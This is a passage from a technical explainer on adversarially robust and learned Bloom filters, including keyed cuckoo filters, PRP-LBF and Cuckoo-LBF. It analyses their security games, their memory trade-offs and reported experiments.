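Once every member has a cell, the program replaces each member with a fingerprint, a short value g(x) that a pseudorandom function computes with a secret key. To answer a query for x, the program computes g(x) and answers yes if either of x's two cells contains that value. A member always gets a yes because one of its two cells holds its fingerprint. If there are about 2/ε possible fingerprints, a new non-member matches each cell with probability about ε/2, so it gets a yes with probability at most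 about ε.

A one-byte fingerprint has 256 possible values, and the false positive rate is about 0.8%. Naor and Yogev give each table 1.1 cells per member, so the two tables need 2.2 million cells, or 2.2 megabytes, for a million addresses. That is nearly twice the size of the plain filter, though there may be more compact ways to store the tables.

The attacker never learns when a bet is favourable. Oved explains that even someone who knew the contents of both tables and the location of each item's cells could not predict g(x) for a new item. Earlier answers therefore do not affect the odds of the next bet.

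An ordinary Bloom filter does not have this property, even if a keyed pseudorandom function computes all its positions. Oved left open whether such a filter passes bet-or-pass, and Tirmazi (2025) proved in *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* that "in all practical cases" it does not. One weakness is that the number of 1s in the array varies slightly between builds, so an attacker can measure the false positive rate with many queries and bet only if the array is fuller than average. For the email provider's filter, a typical variation would change the rate from 1% to about 1.001%, which would violate the formal definition but hardly help a spammer.

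### When fewer errors are the warning sign

Naor and Oved had not settled whether a filter that passes every monotone test must also pass bet-or-pass. Lotan and Naor, in *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* (2025, a different paper from Tirmazi's of the same title), proved that it need not. They also proved that any filter that passes every monotone test passes the always-bet game.

The counterexample is a filter with two modes. With ε = 1%, it has a 99.5% chance of being in a good mode, where the false positive rate is about 0.5%. In the bad mode, the rate is only about 0.06%, but the filter always accepts one non-member that the attacker knows. The attacker sends about 17,000 random queries and counts the false positives. The count is about 85 in the good mode and 11 in the bad mode, so the attacker can tell the modes apart and bet on the known non-member only in the bad mode. The expected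 profit is again about 0.5.

Monotone tests miss this weakness because they react only to extra false positives, and the warning sign here is too few. An operator watching for bursts of errors would also miss it.

| Filter | Always-bet | Monotone tests | Bet-or-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasionally accepts everything | passes | fails | fails |
| Two modes with a special item | passes | passes | fails |
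| Keyed cuckoo filter | passes | passes | passes |

To build the counterexample, Lotan and Naor needed a filter whose false positive rate they could calculate exactly, so they simplified the cuckoo design. Their version computes different fingerprints for the two tables and fills the empty cells with random values. A new non-member then matches each cell with probability exactly ε/2, independently of the other. Subtracting the case in which both match gives:

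false positive rate = ε/2 + ε/2 − (ε/2)² = ε − ε²/4

This rate holds for every new query, whatever the earlier answers were, as long as the total number of queries stays within a preset limit. Replacing the paper's limited-use random function with a pseudorandom function removes that limit, and an efficient attacker can detect only a negligible difference.

### What the proofs assume

Both games fix the set before the queries begin. The scrambling method also works for a growing set. Naor and Yogev built another filter for attackers with unlimited computing power, but they left open how it could handle additions that the attacker chooses. Filić and colleagues developed a model in which the attacker can insert items and read the filter's array, but not its key. Tirmazi proved that a filter secure in that model also passes the always-bet game. It may fail the bet-or-pass game, because Filić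 and colleagues' definition allows a filter that occasionally accepts everything, as Lotan and Naor note.

The proofs for keyed filters also assume that the attacker cannot break the pseudorandom function and does not have the key. Someone who knows both the key and the set can rebuild the filter and search for false positives without sending any queries. Keeping the key secret is harder when several machines use the same filter. Naor and Oved describe web proxies that send one another Bloom filters of their stored pages, so that each can check which of the others has a page. If these filters were keyed, each proxy would need the key to every filter it received, and an attacker who broke into one proxy could find false positives for all of those filters.

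## How can a learned filter inherit the security of its backups?

A secured filter limits false positives only among the queries that reach it. In the standard learned Bloom filter, high-scoring items never reach the backup, so security depends on the secured filter's position as well as its strength. Two other arrangements accept an item only if a secured filter accepts it.

In a sandwiched filter, the secured filter comes before the model and limits the false positives of the whole structure. The inner backup, which comes after the model, is still necessary because without it the structure would reject any member that a hostile model scored low.

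In a routed filter, the model's score only determines which of two secured filters answers the query, so the model itself never accepts or rejects anything. The same is true of the repair with a second backup that Reviriego and colleagues suggested.

| Design | Answers yes when | Can a hostile model make it deny a member? | Limit on false positives with a hostile model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | the model or the backup accepts | no | none |
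| Sandwiched | the front filter accepts, and so does the model or the inner backup | no | the front filter's rate |
| Routed | the filter that the score selects accepts | no | the larger of the two filters' rates |

### Scrambling items before the model sees them

The paper by Almashaqbeh and colleagues began as a manuscript by two of them, Bishop and Tirmazi, whose first attempt was a sandwiched design called the Uptown Bodega Filter. It scrambles every member with a keyed pseudorandom permutation and builds the whole sandwich, including the model, from the scrambled values. To answer a query, the program scrambles the item and passes the result through the sandwich. The design needs extra memory only for one key.

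The filter is secure for the same reason as Naor and Yogev's. Without the key, an attacker cannot predict the scrambled version of a new item, and so cannot craft one that will score highly. But Bishop and Tirmazi saw that scrambling also destroys any structure the model could have learned, and they doubted that the filter had any advantage over a secured filter without a model. They did not prove this, but a counting argument supports them. A set that looks random has no patterns to exploit, so the model and the filters together need at least about n log₂(1/ε) bits. For the email provider's million addresses and a 1% false positive rate, that is 0.83 megabytes, and some filters without a learned component come close to it.

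A designer could instead scramble items only for the filters and give the model the originals. The model could then learn, but a front filter strict enough to meet the target rate would still eliminate any memory saving, as in any sandwiched design.

### PRP-LBF

Bishop and Tirmazi's second attempt used routing. Almashaqbeh and colleagues published it at the cryptography conference ASIACRYPT in 2025 as PRP-LBF (pseudorandom permutation and learned Bloom filter). It adapts the partitioned learned Bloom filter, a memory-saving design by Vaidya and colleagues that groups items by score and gives each group its own filter. PRP-LBF has two groups, and the developer builds it in five steps.

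1. Train a model f and choose a threshold τ.
2. Run the model over the set S. Put the members that score at least τ into S_A and the others into S_B.
3. Choose two independent random keys, K_A and K_B, of λ bits each.
4. For every x in S_A, compute P(K_A, x) and insert the result into Bloom filter A.
5. For every x in S_B, compute P(K_B, x) and insert the result into Bloom filter B.

To answer a query for x, the program computes f(x). If the score is at least τ, it looks up P(K_A, x) in filter A and returns the answer. Otherwise it does the same with P(K_B, x) in filter B. With τ = 0.8, the five queries from the earlier example of the standard design might go as follows.

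| Item | Member? | Score | Filter consulted | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ann | yes | 0.93 | A (holds ann) | yes, rightly |
| bob | yes | 0.30 | B (holds bob) | yes, rightly |
| cleo | no | 0.10 | B | no, rightly |
| dan | no | 0.20 | B (chance match) | yes, wrongly |
| eve | no | 0.95 | A | no, rightly |

In the standard design, a high score was enough for eve to get a yes. Here eve also has to match filter A by chance. The two 128-bit keys take 32 bytes in total, and each query needs one permutation, as in a secured filter without a model.

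A member always gets a yes, because the developer stored it in the filter that its score selects. As in the standard design, this works only if the model gives the same scores at query time as during construction, but routing makes the condition stricter. The standard design still returns a yes if a member's score drifts upwards across the threshold, whereas a routed filter sends the member to a filter that does not hold it if the score crosses in either direction. For a member that scores very close to τ, a rounding difference between two machines could be enough to move the score across.

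### Cuckoo-LBF

Cuckoo-LBF uses the same routing but replaces the two Bloom filters with keyed cuckoo filters, which Naor and Oved proved secure in the bet-or-pass game. It has four tables, Z₁ to Z₄, each with its own hash function, h₁ to h₄, and two keys for a pseudorandom function F.

A member x that scores at least τ goes either into cell h₁(x) of Z₁, as the fingerprint F(K_A, x, 1), or into cell h₂(x) of Z₂, as F(K_A, x, 2). Members with lower scores go into Z₃ or Z₄ in the same way, with the key K_B. To answer a query, the program uses the score to pick a pair of tables and says yes if either of the item's two cells holds the right fingerprint. (The published description of the lookup compares both cells with the fingerprint for the first table. This must be a misprint, because it would deny members stored in the second.)

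The guarantee that the filter never rejects a member now depends on finding a cell for every member. Almashaqbeh and colleagues warn that this takes careful tuning, and they cite Boskov and colleagues, who found false negatives even in leading cuckoo filter programs. The test program that Almashaqbeh and colleagues wrote skips any member it cannot place after 5,000 displacements, and a later query for that member would usually return a false negative. An operator who needs the guarantee should enlarge the tables or start again with new hash functions instead of skipping members.

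### Full and partial adaptivity

The always-bet game carries over to learned filters with one addition, which is that the defender also trains a model.

Almashaqbeh and colleagues also define a full-adaptivity game, in which the attacker can run the defender's programs for assembling training data, training models and building filters. The attacker can run them on any input, as often as an efficient attacker has time to, but the secret keys remain hidden.

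The partial-adaptivity game models a system that the attacker shares with honest users, such as a database. The attacker chooses a fraction α of the t queries and decides when to send them. The other queries are random items from the whole domain, and the attacker sees all the answers. If α = 1, this is the full-adaptivity game.

Real users do not ask for random items, so the partial game is not a realistic model of honest traffic. That does not matter for a filter that is secure in the full game. An attacker who controls every query could include the ones honest users would have sent, so full security covers any mixture of honest and adversarial queries.

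The reverse does not hold, according to Almashaqbeh and colleagues. Their counterexample is a filter that starts accepting everything after t queries for the same item. An attacker who controls all t queries can trigger this, but one who controls fewer would need a random query to be for that item. The example does not quite fit the paper's definitions, which cover only filters that queries do not change, because this filter has to count queries.

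### Why the larger rate is the limit

Suppose the attacker names a non-member x*. If f(x*) ≥ τ, the program says yes only if filter A accepts P(K_A, x*), so x* has to be a false positive of A. If f(x*) < τ, it has to be a false positive of B. The model cannot produce a yes in any other way. If ε_A and ε_B are the false positive rates of the two backups, then:

Pr(attacker wins) ≤ max(ε_A, ε_B) + negl(λ)

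In the email example, with a 5% rate for filter A and 0.5% for filter B, the limit is 5%. This limit also covers a spammer who learns from the answers, unlike the earlier calculation for an added filter without a key.

For mixed traffic, Almashaqbeh and colleagues average the rates. Let α_A and α_B be the shares of all queries that the attacker sends to each backup, and let ε₀ be the false positive rate on ordinary queries. Then:

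false positive rate = α_A ε_A + α_B ε_B + (1 − α_A − α_B) ε₀

If the model wrongly gives high scores to 0.5% of ordinary non-members, ε₀ is about 0.52%. When an attacker sends one query in ten and always aims at filter A, the overall rate rises to about 0.97%. A similar attack on a standard learned filter raised its rate from 1% to 10.9%.

This average assumes that the attacker never repeats a query, a condition missing from the published theorem. An attacker who finds one false positive and keeps sending it succeeds every time, so the overall rate would again exceed 10%.

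The published proof also needs more care in the step from the two cases to the larger rate. That step relies on each backup being secure when the attacker has to bet. But an attacker facing two backups can look at the answers first and then choose which backup to bet against.

Suppose a designer uses two of the flawed filters from the previous section as backups. Each has a 0.5% chance of accepting everything and otherwise a false positive rate of 0.5%. The attacker sends ten non-members to each backup and, if either accepts all ten, bets against that one. At least one backup accepts everything in just under 1% of cases, and in the rest an ordinary bet wins 0.5% of the time. The attacker therefore wins about 1.5% of the time, although neither backup has a rate above 1%. In general, always-bet security of the backups only limits the attacker's chance of winning to ε_A + ε_B, because the attacker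 can win through A with probability at most ε_A and through B with probability at most ε_B.

This problem is negligible for PRP-LBF with ordinary Bloom filters. If the permutation were a random table, a new item's scrambled value would be random regardless of the earlier answers. Its chance of acceptance would then be the share of values that the finished bit array accepts, which varies only slightly between builds. The limit therefore holds for PRP-LBF if ε_A and ε_B are the rates of the two arrays as built. A designer who substitutes another filter that passes only the always-bet game should use the sum instead.

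### Poisoned training data

The argument does not use the error bounds ε_p and ε_n, so it holds however inaccurate the model is, even when both bounds are 1.

An attacker who poisons the training data can change which members go into each backup. But in the always-bet game the attacker chooses the stored set, so a secured backup filter has to stay secure for every set, including the one a poisoned model assigns to it. Almashaqbeh and colleagues conclude that PRP-LBF would stay secure even if the attacker supplied all the training data and nobody checked the labels.

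For the filter to inherit the security of its backups, the model must be independent of their keys. This holds when the developer first builds the filter, because the training program never sees the keys. If the operator later retrains the model on logs that include the filter's answers, the new model may depend on the old keys. The operator has to rebuild the backups after retraining anyway, and should choose new keys then.

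Routing also defeats the attacks by Reviriego and colleagues. In PRP-LBF, a slightly altered copy of a flagged address would probably still get a high score, but its scrambled version looks unrelated to the original's, so filter A accepts it only at the rate ε_A. Knowing the model's features and parameters helps an attacker choose which filter checks a query, but does not help them find a false positive in either filter.

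An attacker who sets the threshold τ cannot bypass the backup filters. Bishop and Tirmazi had to forbid attackers from setting it in their general game, because a standard learned filter with τ = 0 accepts everything. In a routed filter, τ = 0 sends every member and every query to filter A, so the routed filter accepts a query only if filter A does.

### When the model overloads one backup

A Bloom filter's false positive rate depends on how many members it holds, and in a routed filter the model determines that number. If the developer allocates the memory before the split, a corrupted model can put too many members into one backup.

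Almashaqbeh and colleagues give an example with 1.7 million web addresses and half a megabyte for each backup. Taking half a megabyte as 2¹⁹ bytes, each backup has about 4.19 million bits. Solving the memory formula for the error rate gives:

ε = 2^(−ln 2 · m/n)

| Share of members in the fuller backup | Members | Bits per member | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| half | 850,000 | 4.93 | 9% |
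| three quarters | 1,275,000 | 3.29 | 21% |
| all | 1,700,000 | 2.47 | 31% |

These rates assume that the developer chooses the number of hash functions after seeing the split. If the developer had already chosen three, the best whole number for an even split, the worst case would be 35%. The other backup would be empty and accept nothing, but an attacker would have no reason to query it.

The proof is still correct, since 31% is the larger of the two rates. But a developer who promised 9% because each backup had room for half of the members made a promise that depended on the model.

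A good model can cause the same problem. The published theorem for PRP-LBF gives each backup as much memory as the single backup of a standard learned filter, which holds only the members that the model misses. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the email provider's addresses. A backup for the other 100,000 needs 0.14 megabytes to achieve a 0.5% false positive rate. If filter A gets the same 0.14 megabytes for the 900,000 recognised addresses, its false positive rate is about 56%. That much memory is therefore enough only if the model recognises no more than about half of the members.

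The remedy is to set the sizes after the split. The developer has to run the model over every member anyway, so the numbers n_A and n_B are known before anyone builds the backups. For the same target rate ε in both, the total memory is:

m_A + m_B = (n_A + n_B) log₂(1/ε) / ln 2 = n log₂(1/ε) / ln 2

The two filters need the same total memory for every split, so a hostile model cannot make them larger or raise the false positive rate above ε. A plain secured Bloom filter with the same rate would need exactly as much memory, without the additional memory for the model. A routed filter of this type can therefore save memory only if the designer allows the two filters' rates to differ.

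In Cuckoo-LBF, the fingerprint length sets the false positive rate, so an overloaded backup runs out of cells instead of producing more false positives. Suppose each backup is sized for half of the members and has two tables, each with 1.1 cells per expected member. If the model sends all the members to one backup, that backup has only 1.1 cells per member in total, while cuckoo hashing with two tables needs about two. A carefully written program would stop and report the failure. If the program instead skipped the members it could not place, the filter would later report many of them as absent.

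### What happens if filters share a key

In the full-adaptivity game, the attacker can have the defender's program build filters for sets the attacker chooses. Almashaqbeh and colleagues do not make clear whether the program draws a new key each time or reuses the key of the filter under attack. Their theorem is true only if the program draws a new key each time.

If the program reuses the key and the hash functions, the attacker can find a false positive of a keyed Bloom filter.

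1. Ask for a filter for the original set S, which gives the same bit array as the one under attack.
2. Replace one member of S with a candidate x and ask for a filter for the new set.
3. Compare the two arrays. If every bit that is 1 in the new array is also 1 in the original, then all of x's positions are already 1 in the original, and the filter under attack will accept x.
4. Otherwise, try another candidate.

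With a 1% false positive rate, this takes about 100 attempts. The attacker can then name x and win without ever querying the filter.

If each run of the building program draws a new key, the attacker learns nothing from the results about the filter under attack. Anyone who knows how the program works could run it privately with their own keys, so access to it gives the attacker nothing new. On that reading, full adaptivity is hardly stronger than the always-bet game. But the paper's result that always-bet security does not imply full adaptivity needs a stronger game, because its counterexample is a filter that stores its secret key in its memory, and the attack works only if the attacker can see that filter's key.

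The game was clearer in the earlier manuscript, where Bishop and Tirmazi gave the attacker the finished filter and model but not the keys. PRP-LBF is also secure in this game because only the key has to stay secret, as Naor and Yogev noted. An attacker who has the array can see which bits are 1 but cannot tell which positions a new item maps to. This makes the theorem more useful, since it covers an intruder who copies the filter from a server that keeps its keys in separate, protected hardware.

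Key reuse is a practical danger as well as a gap in the security definition. In *Probabilistic Data Structures in Adversarial Environments*, Clayton, Patton and Shrimpton (2019) analysed Bloom filters and two related structures under powerful attacks. Their results for the traditional versions were largely negative, but they proved that simple additions such as secret keys or salts (random values mixed into the hashing) make the structures secure with little overhead. An operator may still be reluctant to use a different secret for each structure. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes this problem for sketches, which are compact summaries that can count distinct users. Analysts can merge two sketches only if both use the same secret salt, and changing the salt means keeping the raw data and recomputing every sketch.

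Bloom filters have the same limitation, because combining two arrays works only if an item has the same positions in both. Suppose a security company builds filters from lists that its customers upload, and uses one key and one set of hash functions for all of them. A customer could upload a short list with and without an address, then compare the two arrays to find the address's positions. They could then check those positions in any other customer's array they managed to copy. Cuckoo-LBF needs a new key for each filter for the same reason, since uploading an item would reveal its fingerprint.

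### Which games each filter passes

Almashaqbeh and colleagues prove PRP-LBF secure in the always-bet, partial-adaptivity and full-adaptivity games. They prove Cuckoo-LBF secure in the always-bet game and in a learned version of bet-or-pass.

Cuckoo-LBF is secure in the bet-or-pass game because an attacker can decline to bet. Suppose an attacker could expect a profit against the whole structure. A player who faces only backup A could build backup B privately, run the attacker's strategy, and pass whenever the bet would go to B. A player who faces only backup B could do the reverse. The two players' expected profits add up to the attacker's, so if the attacker's profit is more than negligible, at least one of theirs is too. But Naor and Oved proved that nobody can make such a profit against a keyed cuckoo filter. The same argument gives the larger of the two rates as a limit for Cuckoo-LBF,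 without the complication that arose for PRP-LBF. The argument fails in the always-bet game, because a player who faces only backup A cannot pass when the strategy bets against B.

Almashaqbeh and colleagues leave open whether Cuckoo-LBF is secure under full and partial adaptivity, but their other results appear to imply that it is. In the full-adaptivity game, the attacker has the same access as in the learned bet-or-pass game but cannot pass. A full-adaptivity attacker is therefore a bet-or-pass attacker who always bets, and can win with probability at most negligibly above ε. Security under partial adaptivity then follows from security under full adaptivity.

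| Game | PRP-LBF | Cuckoo-LBF |
|---|---|---|
| Always-bet | proved | proved |
| Partial adaptivity | proved | follows from bet-or-pass |
| Full adaptivity, with a new key for each filter | proved | follows from bet-or-pass |
| Bet-or-pass | fails with ordinary Bloom filters as backups | proved |

PRP-LBF fails bet-or-pass because some builds are slightly fuller than others, the same reason Tirmazi found in keyed Bloom filters without a model.

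All these proofs assume an efficient attacker and a fixed set. Almashaqbeh and colleagues leave open how to build learned filters that withstand attackers with unlimited computing power, change their memory after each query, or accept new members. Accepting new members would bring back the overloading problem even with an uncorrupted model, because an attacker could fill backup A by adding only items that score above τ. A limit on total additions would not prevent this, so the operator would have to limit additions to each backup separately.

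## What does the guarantee cost, and when is the learned part still worth having?

In a routed filter, an attacker's success rate is at most the error rate of the weaker backup. A designer can make that limit as low as a plain secured filter's by giving both backups the plain filter's error rate, but the backups then take as much memory as the plain filter, and the model needs additional memory. To save memory, the designer has to let one backup err more often. Almashaqbeh and colleagues do not derive this trade-off, but it follows from the memory formula for Bloom filters.

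### What unequal rates save

Let n be the number of members and g the share of them that score at least τ. Backup A holds those members and has a false positive rate of ε_A. Backup B holds the rest and has a rate of ε_B. Together they need:

memory = (g log₂(1/ε_A) + (1 − g) log₂(1/ε_B)) n / ln 2

Lowering either rate takes more memory. So if an operator wants to hold every attacker to a rate of ε, a plain secured Bloom filter will always be smaller than a routed one, however good the classifier is.

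A classifier can improve the error rate on ordinary queries. Let h be the share of ordinary non-members that score at least τ. Their overall false positive rate is h ε_A + (1 − h) ε_B. A good model sends many members to backup A but few non-members, so raising ε_A saves a lot of memory and causes few extra errors. To minimize memory for a target rate F on ordinary queries, Sato and Matsui (2025), in *Cascaded Learned Bloom Filter for Optimizing Model-Filter Size Balance and Fast Rejection*, set a backup's false positive rate to Fg/h, where g and h are the shares of members and non-members it receives.

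In the email example, the model recognises half of the million addresses and wrongly accepts 0.5% of non-members, and the target rate is 1%. The rule gives backup A a rate of 1% × 50/0.5, which is 100%. A filter that accepts everything takes no memory, so the most compact routed filter is the standard learned Bloom filter, which has no protection against high-scoring items. The designer can choose any design between that filter and one with equal rates. Every row below has the same 1% rate on ordinary queries.

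| Backup A's rate (the attacker's limit) | Backup B's rate | Memory for both | Largest model that still saves memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.20 MB | none |
| 5% | 0.98% | 0.99 MB | 0.21 MB |
| 10% | 0.95% | 0.90 MB | 0.29 MB |
| 20% | 0.90% | 0.82 MB | 0.38 MB |
| 50% | 0.75% | 0.73 MB | 0.47 MB |
| 100% | 0.50% | 0.69 MB | 0.51 MB |

Raising the attacker's limit from 1% to 5% brings two-fifths of the greatest possible saving, and this first increase saves the most space relative to the security given up. With a model of 0.1 megabytes, the whole structure would be about 9% smaller than the plain filter. But a plain secured filter with a 5% rate would take only 0.78 megabytes, so the 5% row makes sense only for an operator who wants a 1% rate on ordinary queries and can accept 5% under attack.

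When both backups follow the Fg/h rule, the saving per member is D / ln 2 bits, where:

D = g log₂(g/h) + (1 − g) log₂((1 − g)/(1 − h))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently the model scores members and non-members. For the email provider's model, the saving is 4.1 bits per address. The target F does not appear in the formula, so a strict filter and a loose one save the same number of bits, as long as the rule does not set a rate above 100%. The total saving grows with the number of members, while the model often does not need to grow. With ten thousand addresses instead of a million, the 5% row would save about two kilobytes before subtracting the model's size, and hardly any useful classifier is that small.

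### How much hostile traffic cancels the gain

A designer can also keep the total memory fixed and get fewer errors. The phishing experiment in *The Case for Learned Index Structures* provides measurements for calculating this trade-off. Its 0.026-megabyte network recognised 45% of 1.7 million addresses and wrongly accepted 0.5% of non-members. A plain filter that wrongly accepts 1% of non-members takes 2.04 megabytes.

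Suppose a routed filter gets the same 2.04 megabytes, including the network. Let ε₀ be its rate on ordinary non-members, and let a share α of all queries for non-members come from an attacker who never repeats one and always aims at backup A. The overall rate is α ε_A + (1 − α) ε₀. It equals the plain filter's rate ε when:

α = (ε − ε₀) / (ε_A − ε₀)

| Backup A's rate | Backup B's rate | Rate on ordinary queries | Hostile share at which the plain filter catches up |
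|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.63% | 0.64% | 27% |
| 5% | 0.30% | 0.32% | 14% |
| 20% | 0.10% | 0.20% | 4% |
| 100% (standard design) | 0.03% | 0.53% | 0.5% |

In the first three rows, designs with lower error rates on ordinary queries tolerate less attack. With backup A at 20%, ordinary users see a fifth as many errors as with the plain filter, but the advantage disappears if one query in 25 is hostile. The standard design, in the last row, is worse in both respects. At this threshold it spends all its memory on low-scoring items and lets every high-scoring error through, so putting a modest filter behind the model helps even when nobody attacks. A stricter threshold would help the standard design on ordinary queries, but not against an attacker who chooses queries that score above it.

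The crossing point has an upper limit that tuning cannot raise, even if the model takes no memory. If backup A is the weaker filter, a routed filter can beat a plain one of the same size only while A's share of non-member queries is smaller than its share of members. Equal memory fixes the geometric mean of the two backups' false-positive rates, weighted by members, at the plain filter's rate. The routed filter's overall rate is the arithmetic mean of the same two rates, weighted by queries. When A's two shares are equal, the weights match, so the overall rate is at least the plain filter's, and sending A more queries only raises it. For the phishing network, the limit is about 45% hostile queries.

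### The published half-way point

Almashaqbeh and colleagues conclude that PRP-LBF has a lower false positive rate than Naor and Yogev's secured Bloom filter as long as at most half of the traffic is hostile. Their numerical analysis compares the two designs on a list of 1.7 million web addresses, with two megabytes for each design. PRP-LBF uses one megabyte for the model and half a megabyte for each of its two backups. In the analysis, the attacker divides the hostile queries equally between the backups.

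The answer depends on how many of the addresses each backup holds, which their list of parameters does not include. The table below applies their formulas to two possible splits, taking a megabyte as 2²⁰ bytes. The plain secured filter has a rate of 0.87%.

| Share of addresses in backup A | Backup A's rate | Backup B's rate | Overall rate with no hostile queries | Hostile share at the crossing |
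|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 4.8% | the learned filter is never ahead |
| 90% | 27% | below 0.001% | 0.63% | 1.9% |

Neither split reproduces the half-way point. With an even split, PRP-LBF does worse than the plain filter even without an attack. With 90% of the addresses in backup A, it does better at first, but it loses that advantage once about 1.9% of queries are hostile, or about 1% if the attacker sends them all to A. Counting a megabyte as a million bytes raises the 1.9% to 2.5% and changes nothing else of importance. When half of the queries are hostile and divided equally between the backups, PRP-LBF's false positive rate is at least 5.7% for every possible split, more than six times the plain filter's. Bishop and Tirmazi's earlier manuscript avoided choosing a split by assuming, as a pessimistic bound, that each backup holds the whole list. By the same formulas, that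 assumption gives a rate of about 16% even with no hostile queries.

The comparison also slightly favors the learned filter. The analysis treats half of the ordinary queries as unable to cause an error in backup B, which roughly halves PRP-LBF's error rate on ordinary traffic, but makes no such reduction for the plain filter.

The likely cause is the one-megabyte model. It takes half of the budget, and the analysis assumes that it wrongly accepts 2.3% of non-members, a quarter of the rate for a Bloom filter of the same size. That ratio comes from a measurement of a complete learned filter, including its backup, rather than a model alone. The real network in the phishing experiment was about forty times smaller and wrongly accepted only 0.5%. With that network, and with backup A at 2%, the crossing point for equally divided hostile queries is 53%, close to the published claim. So the claim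 can be true of a small, accurate model if the attacker wastes half of the attempts on the stronger backup. An attacker who knows the model has no reason to do that, and the crossing point then falls to 27%. Almashaqbeh and colleagues also find that PRP-LBF does worse as more hostile queries go to the weaker backup.

### Error rates in experiments

Almashaqbeh and colleagues also built their filters and tested them on ordinary queries. The setting is a web browser that warns users about malicious addresses, which Google Chrome once did with a Bloom filter. The data set has about 223,000 malicious addresses, which go into the filter, and 428,000 harmless ones. The researchers trained classifiers on 20 features, such as an address's length and number of digits, and reported results for two simple types, a naive Bayes classifier and a linear support vector classifier. They subtracted the model's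 size from the memory budget and divided the rest equally between the two backups. Then they queried a random tenth of the harmless addresses and counted the false positives.

PRP-LBF had a lower false positive rate than the secured Bloom filter at the same memory, and Cuckoo-LBF usually did better than the keyed cuckoo filter. Cuckoo-LBF was slightly worse in one case, which Almashaqbeh and colleagues attribute to the equal division of memory. In a second set of runs with larger memory budgets, the learned and plain filters performed equally well once memory was no longer scarce. Almashaqbeh and colleagues have published the code for the experiments and the numerical analysis.

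These results show that a secured learned filter can keep a real advantage on ordinary traffic. The test contained no hostile queries, so it does not show how the filter behaves under attack. But because the model took part of the memory, at least one of PRP-LBF's backups must have been less accurate than the plain filter, and an attacker who targeted that backup would have done better than against the plain filter. The Cuckoo-LBF results need more caution because the test program skips members that do not fit, which lowers the false positive rate, and the paper reports only false positives.

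In February 2026, Sabale and colleagues published a broader comparison of ordinary learned filters with two alternatives that use no classifier. They did not test PRP-LBF or Cuckoo-LBF, but they did test the partitioned filter from which PRP-LBF takes its routing, and adding a keyed permutation should hardly change that filter's error rate on ordinary queries. The tests covered lists of malicious addresses, malware files and network traffic, with up to 8.5 million items, and every filter had the same total size, including any model.

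When each item was queried once, the partitioned filter was the most accurate, and learned filters reached false positive rates up to a hundred times lower than the others. Learned filters lost that advantage under a more realistic pattern, in which a few items account for most of the queries. The same learned filter's rate could change by orders of magnitude between training runs, and on one list it came close to 50%. This is largely because the most popular item accounts for about 38% of queries in the test distribution, so the measured rate jumps if that item is a non-member that the model accepts.

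Retraining did not reliably reduce errors. When the experimenters replaced the stored set in stages and retrained the model after each one, error rates fell sharply on the network data but generally rose on the malicious addresses and the malware.

A bigger model did not reliably help either. On the largest list of web addresses, a 4.1-megabyte random forest reached 70% accuracy in one training run and a one-kilobyte logistic regression reached 63%. When the experimenters gave the model most of a fixed amount of memory, false positive rates rose well above 10% because too little remained for the backups. Sato and Matsui also optimise the model's size. They train a model made of many small parts and keep only as many as save more memory in the backups than they take up, which cut total memory by up to 17% compared with the partitioned filter.

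### The cost in time

A model takes time as well as memory. Sabale and colleagues found that learned filters took between a thousand and ten thousand times as long to answer a query as an adaptive filter. They also took at least a hundred times as long to build as either of the two filters they were compared with, mostly because of training. Sabale and colleagues note that earlier studies often computed the model's scores in advance and didn't count that time.

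Part of the gap arises because the learned filters ran in Python and their rivals in C or C++. Sabale and colleagues argue that the gap is too large to be due to the language alone, since computing the score took far longer than querying the backup filter. But the scores also came from a Python library, so the figure of ten thousand reflects the available software rather than the design. Sato and Matsui's filters, written in C++, reject non-members up to 65 times faster than the partitioned filter. Their structure alternates small models with Bloom filters, so it can answer many queries without running the whole model.

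Whether the delay matters depends on what the filter protects. For a non-member, Sato and Matsui give the expected time as approximately:

time = t + f T

Here t is the time the filter takes to reject an item, f is its false positive rate, and T is the time of the slow lookup that follows a yes. A model saves time only if it adds less to t than it removes from f T. In the phishing example, with backup A at 5%, the false positive rate falls from 1% to 0.32%, so the model has to run in under 0.7 microseconds if a lookup takes 100 microseconds, or under 68 microseconds if a lookup takes 10 milliseconds. A database on fast storage will therefore seldom gain speed from a learned filter, but a browser that has to query a distant server might.

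### False positives that an attacker repeats

Sabale and colleagues also tested the filters with hostile queries. They sent each filter ten million queries and recorded the false positives from the first half. In the second half, they replaced some of the queries with those false positives, so that hostile queries made up between 2% and 10% of the total. The learned filters' error rates rose steadily as the share of hostile queries increased.

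The same was true of the stacked filter, one of the two alternatives without a classifier. Its first layer stores the members, its second stores common false positives found in a sample of past queries, and later layers continue to alternate between the two. It did very well when popular queries stayed popular, but it cannot correct a false positive that was missing from its sample.

A secured learned filter would have done no better in this test, because repeated queries do not count as wins in the security games. PRP-LBF and Cuckoo-LBF never change after construction, so an attacker can reuse a false positive. The same is true of a keyed Bloom filter without a model.

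The adaptive filter, the other alternative, corrects its mistakes. It stores a fingerprint of each member, taken from the start of the member's hash, instead of setting bits. Suppose bob's fingerprint is 0110 and the hash of a non-member, dan, also starts with 0110.

1. A query for dan gets a yes, and the database behind the filter looks for dan and finds nothing.
2. The database reports the mistake to the filter.
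3. The filter looks up which member the fingerprint belongs to, in a table called the reverse map, and finds bob.
4. It computes bob's full hash, say 0110 1011, and stores the longer version.
5. The hash of dan continues 0010, so the next query for dan gets a no.

A query for bob still returns yes, because the longer fingerprint also comes from bob's hash. The formal guarantee is that every query for a non-member, including a repeated one, returns yes with probability at most ε, whatever the earlier answers were. Over a long sequence, the number of false positives stays roughly proportional to ε. In the hostile test, the adaptive filter's error rate stayed low and nearly constant, up to a thousand times lower than the other filters', and its lookups were the fastest. When each item came up only once, correcting past errors helped little, and the adaptive filter's error rate was higher than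 that of the partitioned and stacked filters.

The guarantee requires a reverse map that holds the entire set, which takes 25 megabytes for the email provider. The map can sit on a slow disk, because the filter reads it only after a mistake, and in a database the stored records can serve as the map. The size comparison by Sabale and colleagues appears to leave the map out. Something also has to detect each of the filter's mistakes. A database does so automatically, but a mail server that has discarded the full list and relies on the filter alone cannot detect when it has let through a sender who isn't on the list.

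| Attack | Standard learned filter | Secured learned filter | Adaptive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter a known false positive slightly | often works | works only at the backup's rate | works only at the rate ε |
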